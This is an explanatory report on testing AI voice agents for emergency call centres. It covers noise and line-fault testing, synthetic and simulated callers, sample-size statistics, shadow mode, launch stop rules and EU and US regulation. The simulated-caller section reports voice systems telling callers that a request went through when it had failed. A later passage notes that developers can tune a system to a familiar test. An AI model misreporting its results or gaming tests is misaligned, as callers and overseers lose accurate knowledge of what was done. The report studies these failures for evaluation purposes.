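The first stage is to play the centre's own recordings through the system, because they contain the words, accents and screams of the people who actually call. Earlier tests on real calls had to leave out unintelligible speech because nobody could write a correct transcript. An agency can include these calls, and silent ones, if it scores what the system does rather than its transcript, because the correct action in both cases is to bring in a person.

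The recordings should go through the complete installation at normal speed, including the phone equipment and the software that detects speech. Mansoor and colleagues found that Qwen3-ASR left out 32% of whispered words with their original speech detection settings, but 6% after they relaxed them. A vendor's published accuracy wouldn't reveal a mistake like this in the buyer's own settings.

Recordings can't show how a conversation with the system would go. The caller on the recording is answering a human call-taker's questions and can't respond if the system asks something else.

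### Added noise and line faults

Next, the tester damages the recordings with noise, lost packets and poor compression. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this called TRACE. The same system handles the original recording and a damaged copy, starting fresh each time. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much harm the damage did. If the system fails on both, it has a problem that the added damage didn't cause.

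In one example, a customer asks an agent to send a package to fifteen Oak Street, but the damaged copy of the recording has silence in place of "fifteen". The agent passes only if it asks for the number and then places the right order. It fails if it guesses the number, even correctly, or if it orders a delivery to the wrong address and cancels it later. Both rules suit an emergency line, since an ambulance that sets off for the wrong house loses time even if it turns round.

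Ivry and colleagues haven't yet tried TRACE on real agents, and the results in their example are invented. The example also adds no noise to the customer's answer when the agent asks again, which they say may miss some failures. A smoke alarm would still be sounding during that second answer, so an emergency test should degrade the audio throughout the call.

The noise also has to be loud enough to challenge the system. *EVA-Bench* offers eight backgrounds, including a crying baby and construction work, but by default the speech is 15 decibels louder than the noise. In the Swiss test by Moser and colleagues, noise did little harm when the speech was louder by about that much and a lot when the noise was slightly louder than the speech, so almost any current system might pass at the default setting.

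### Actors and consenting speakers

Unlike recordings, live volunteers can interrupt the system, misunderstand a question or hand the phone to someone else. The agency should recruit people with local accents and people whose speech is affected by illness, and use actors to simulate panic. It should give all these callers a situation instead of a script, because people often soften their accents when they read aloud. They should call on their own phones from kitchens and roadsides, and give real local street names.

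This stage is labor-intensive. If each person makes 20 calls a day, 3,000 calls take 150 person-days. The test calls also lack real fear, and volunteers who drink under supervision will probably be less drunk than some real callers.

### Whether synthetic voices predict results with people

Synthetic voices cost much less, but they estimate error rates poorly. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) compared 507 recordings of Turkish volunteers reading sentences with versions of the same sentences from several speech synthesisers. The team ran both versions through six recognisers, then calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would have estimated the true error rate as well as each synthetic set did.

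| Test set | Worth in real recordings |
|---|---|
| Standard voice from the XTTS synthesiser | 9 |
| The same voice with the original recording's background noise and sound quality | 45 |
| XTTS copy of each speaker's voice | 32 |
| Chatterbox copy of each voice, with the original noise and sound quality | 122 |
| VoxCPM2 copy of each voice | 3 |
| The 507 real recordings | 251 |

The estimate of 122 is uncertain, with a likely range of 49 to 239, and it fell to 70 when the team used 19 recognisers. The most useful warning comes from VoxCPM2. Its copies were the closest to the real voices by a software measure, and they best predicted which sentences would cause errors. But the recognisers' error rate was 10.2 percentage points lower on the copies than on the real people, so even a convincing voice can make a system look better than it is.

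Making more synthetic recordings wouldn't solve this, because the main problem is that they differ from real speech in a consistent way. So 3,000 successful calls with synthetic voices are much weaker evidence than 3,000 with people. Synthetic speech is better for shortlisting recognisers. In the main Chatterbox test, the six recognisers ranked in the right order even with the standard voice. But these volunteers were reading calmly, and the difference between synthetic and real speech may be larger for frightened callers.

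The gap between a recogniser's error rates on synthetic and real speech can also be larger if the vendor trained it on synthetic speech. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) reports that a recogniser trained this way had an error rate of 2.1% on synthetic children's speech and 16.4% on real children's speech. Buyers should ask which synthesisers the vendor used for training and test the system with speech from different ones.

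A person should listen to every synthetic street name used in testing. Testers often check a synthesiser's pronunciation by running its speech through a recogniser, but *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) found that a recogniser missed 32.9% of very rare words in recordings of people, compared with 1.5% of common ones. If testers discard every name the recogniser gets wrong, they will throw out many correctly spoken names and keep the ones that are easy to recognise.

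### Simulated callers

A simulated caller is a language model that uses a synthetic voice to play the part of a caller. It works from a brief, such as "your husband has collapsed and you don't know the house number", and improvises its replies. It can make thousands of calls overnight, so it is useful for finding faults in how the system handles a conversation.

No published test seems to have used simulated emergency callers, but customer-service tests have exposed serious failures. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers made 4,200 calls to 14 voice systems about electricity bills. Each caller had two to four requests, and a call counted as complete only if the system had said and done everything correctly. The best system, Grok Voice, completed 44.7% of its calls.

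A television in the background caused by far the most failures. On average, the systems completed 8.6% of calls with a television on, compared with 27.4% with a busy café in the background, 41.4% with a street, and 38.7% with no background sound. Some systems answered the broadcast as if it were the caller, or cancelled their own replies. The researchers had turned off noise reduction for at least one system, and better settings might have helped. Still, many people who call for an ambulance are at home with the television on, and a test with only traffic noise would have missed the problem.

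Caller satisfaction surveys wouldn't have found these failures either. In 2,072 calls, the simulated customers believed they had got what they wanted, but the system had failed in 54.2% of those calls. Customers can't tell that a payment has failed if the system tells them it went through. Testers of an emergency system have to compare what it told the caller with what it sent to the dispatch software.

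One successful test call is weak evidence that a system is reliable, because the same situation can turn out differently next time. In three attempts at each of 100 tasks, a typical system had both successes and failures on 45 of them, although the background noise also changed between attempts.

Simulated callers make mistakes too. Meyer and colleagues, who work for the company that ran the simulations, discarded 305 calls in which the caller had skipped a request, hung up too early or otherwise failed to follow instructions. Ray and colleagues examined two groups of failed conversations from their own test, 91 in total, and found that the simulated customer had caused 21% of the failures in one group and 10% in the other. People therefore need to listen to the failed calls before attributing the failures to the system.

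The more serious problem is that simulated callers are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out customer-service tasks by text chat and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, gave more of their information at once, and tended to change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them. More capable language models didn't reliably make the simulators more realistic. The 451 people were calm and playing a part, so simulators presumably differ even more from panicked callers.

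Current simulators also leave out some of what makes emergency calls hard. The one that Ray and colleagues built receives the agent's words as text, so its simulated caller can't mishear a question. *EVA-Bench* can give a caller an accent or difficult behaviour, but not both, because each needs a separate voice. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), an earlier test by Meyer's team, doesn't separate the effects of accent and packet loss or include a comparison with real customers, and leaves both to future work.

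### Breaking the system on purpose

A system that understands every word can still lose a caller if the equipment around it fails. In Copenhagen, overloaded servers kept the cardiac arrest software from processing about a quarter of the calls. The tester should cause such faults deliberately:

| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The line drops in mid-sentence | The incident stays open and a person gets an alert |
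| Nobody answers a transfer | The system stays on the line and tries another route |
| No call-taker is free | The caller hears this and joins the right queue, with credit for time already spent |
| The language model stops replying | Telephone equipment sends the call to a person within seconds |
| The dispatch software rejects a request | The system doesn't tell the caller that help is coming |
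| Ten times the usual number of calls arrive | Calls the system can't take go to people |

Some tests should combine faults, since a storm can bring a flood of calls and bad lines just when no staff are free.

### How many calls are enough

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of calls, and each call is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n calls without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough calls to bring that chance down to 5%:

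n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To show that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, a test needs 2,995 calls, or about 3,000, without a failure. More generally, if n calls pass without a failure, the rate is probably below 3/n.

Even a system that fails only once in 10,000 calls has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000, and so of not passing this test. The agency could instead run about 4,700 calls and allow one failure, or about 6,300 and allow two, with the same confidence. It has to choose before the test starts, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if the agency keeps adding calls until the system passes.

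The failure must also be possible on every call counted. A call about a parked car doesn't test whether the system misses emergencies, so a limit on missed emergencies requires 3,000 emergency calls.

Calls from the same person aren't fully independent, because a system that misunderstands someone once is likely to do it again. A standard correction is

effective number of calls = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

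Here m is the number of calls per person and ρ measures how alike one person's calls are, from 0 to 1. If 100 volunteers make 30 calls each and ρ is 0.1, their 3,000 calls give about as much information as 770 independent calls. Even if none of the calls failed, the test would only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 260. It is better to recruit more people and have each make fewer calls.

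### Choosing among 324 combinations

Three noise levels, three line qualities, three emotional states, six accents and two states of sobriety make 324 combinations. Testing each with 3,000 calls would take 972,000 calls.

Software testers usually deal with this by covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. The test must include a drunk caller on a bad line and a frightened caller with each accent, for example, but not every mixture of all five conditions. The conditions here make 111 pairs, and 18 well-chosen combinations can cover them all. Fewer wouldn't be enough, because six accents and three noise levels already make 18 pairs, and each combination includes only one of those.

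Spreading 3,000 calls over the 18 combinations gives about 167 for each. If the system never fails, the results support these limits:

| Calls included | Number of calls | Failure rate probably below |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| One noise level | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| One accent | 500 | 0.6% |
| One combination | 167 | 1.8% |

The 0.1% applies only to this artificial mixture of callers, in which half might be drunk. To estimate the rate on a real line, the agency would have to weight each combination by how often it occurs there.

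This method assumes that no serious failure requires three conditions at once. The values of the five conditions can form 351 groups of three, and 18 combinations can include at most 180 of them. A system might understand callers who are drunk, have a Scottish accent or are on a bad line, and even callers with any two of these conditions, but fail when all three occur together.

The limited evidence on combined problems is fairly reassuring. In the shopping tests by Ray and colleagues, noise, accents and interruptions together lowered each of the three agents' performance by less than the sum of their separate effects. But the difference ranged from 1 percentage point for Google's agent to 6 for xAI's, so a buyer shouldn't assume a new system will follow the same pattern.

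The agency should add some dangerous combinations of conditions to the tests by hand, such as a caller with an unfamiliar accent whispering while a television is on. When a combination fails, the tester can change one condition at a time to find which ones contribute to the failure.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the system listens to live calls but nobody acts on its output. The agency can see how well the system performs with the real mix of callers and during the busiest hours, and check whether its confidence scores match its accuracy. Because the system doesn't speak, the agency can't learn at this stage whether its questions work or how callers react to a machine. Listening to live calls raises privacy questions that the agency should settle first.

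The call-taker's record is a useful comparison but doesn't always contain the right answer. Copenhagen's dispatchers missed about a quarter of cardiac arrests, so the agency should also check what the ambulance crew or hospital found.

Missed emergencies are hard to find among thousands of routine calls. If the system classifies 10,000 calls as routine and reviewers find no mistakes in a random sample of 300, up to 1% of the 10,000, or 100 calls, could still be wrong by the 3/n rule. Reviewers should also listen to calls that are more likely to be missed emergencies, such as those where the same person rang again within the hour. They should keep the two samples separate, because only the random one gives a fair estimate of the error rate.

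Shadow mode on a non-emergency line takes a long time to show how often a system misses emergencies. If 1% of callers have an emergency, it takes 300,000 calls to collect 3,000 emergencies. About 35,000 calls, roughly the number the agent in Lake County, Indiana, handled within months, would include only 350. If the system missed none of those, the test would show a miss rate below about 0.9%.

### A limited launch with a stop rule

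The system should first answer calls during a few quiet hours, when a person can take over immediately. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that one centre, Westcomm Regional Dispatch, planned a phased rollout. Quiet hours are safer but also easier for the system, so the agency should then add busier periods in steps.

A stop rule says in advance which results will end the launch. Without one, it is easy to explain away each failure as a freak event. Suppose a serious failure means missing an emergency or sending help to the wrong address, and the launch covers 3,000 calls:

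| True rate of serious failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 80% |

A reasonable compromise is to pause the launch at the first failure until someone has found the cause, and to end it at the second. Ending it at the first failure would reject many good systems, while doing nothing until the second would let some bad ones continue. The shift supervisor should be able to stop the system without asking the vendor, and the centre needs enough staff on duty to take the calls when that happens.

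### After launch and after updates

Monitoring after launch uses the same measures as the tests. Reviewers keep listening to a random sample of calls each month, and the agency tracks what happened to callers afterward. Some agencies lack the records to do this. Seattle, for example, lacks figures on how long callers wait for ambulances ordered by the nurse line.

This evidence applies only to the version that produced it. If reviewers check 300 calls a month, they need ten months to reach 3,000, and a major update in the ninth month means starting again. Some vendors change their systems without announcing it. Moser and colleagues note that recapp, the best recogniser in their test, changes continuously and has no fixed version. An emergency centre's contract should let the centre stay on one version until it has tested the next.

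After an update, the agency should compare results on individual calls as well as totals. Suppose the old version failed on 50 of 1,000 recordings and the new one fails on 45. The new version may have fixed 25 of the old failures and introduced 20 new ones. If most of the 20 new failures involve callers with the same accent, the agency should reject the update even though the total fell. Ivry and colleagues also recommend testing on some cases that nobody used while developing the change, because developers can tune a system to a familiar test without improving it on other calls.

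A new recogniser or language model justifies repeating every stage. For a small change, such as a longer pause before the system replies, the recordings and a few hundred simulated calls may be enough. The agency should also retest when the calls change, for example after a switch to a new phone network, even if the vendor hasn't changed anything.

### What the rules require

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or decide which emergencies get help first are high-risk. As published in 2024, the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds set in advance, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. It doesn't define that level for emergency calls.

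These duties apply from 2 December 2027. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A system that meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, so vendors have no official accuracy standard to meet.

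Systems already in use may have longer. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, mentions a grace period for them. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the newsletter datalawgy, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which would include most emergency centres. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the delay doesn't cover the separate transparency duties for AI that interacts directly with people. Callers in the EU should therefore already be told that they are speaking to a machine, unless it is obvious.

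It's less clear whether an agent on a non-emergency line counts as high-risk. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a vendor could say its agent only handles noise complaints. But if the agent also decides which callers to transfer to 112, Europe's emergency number, it is arguably classifying emergency calls. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on emergency calls. They won't be binding even when final, and the Commission has set no date for adopting them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

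US agencies give advice but don't require any particular accuracy test. CISA recommends that centres write an AI implementation plan, assess the risks to their data and security, and list the data they hold. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI as a decision-support tool and says it can accurately transcribe addresses and names. It gives no error rates, and in the later street-name study, speech recognisers got 44% of the names wrong.

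APCO and NENA, the associations of emergency call professionals, don't seem to have published an accuracy test either. APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* describes a standard on best practices for AI in emergency centres, which APCO announced in October 2025. A working group is writing the standard, but no text seems to have appeared by December 2026. The published list of planned topics includes training, cybersecurity and legal questions, but not accuracy. According to APCO, the two associations' 2025 quality assurance standard contains more guidance on AI than the previous version, so it may help a centre decide how to review the system's calls.

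Many 911 centres are too small to collect 3,000 suitable emergency recordings, so a shared test would help more than another list of principles. An association or public agency could collect recordings from many centres, with strong privacy protection, and run each vendor's system on them. It would have to keep the recordings secret from vendors, who could otherwise train their systems on them. Each centre would still need to test its own street names, phone lines and transfers.
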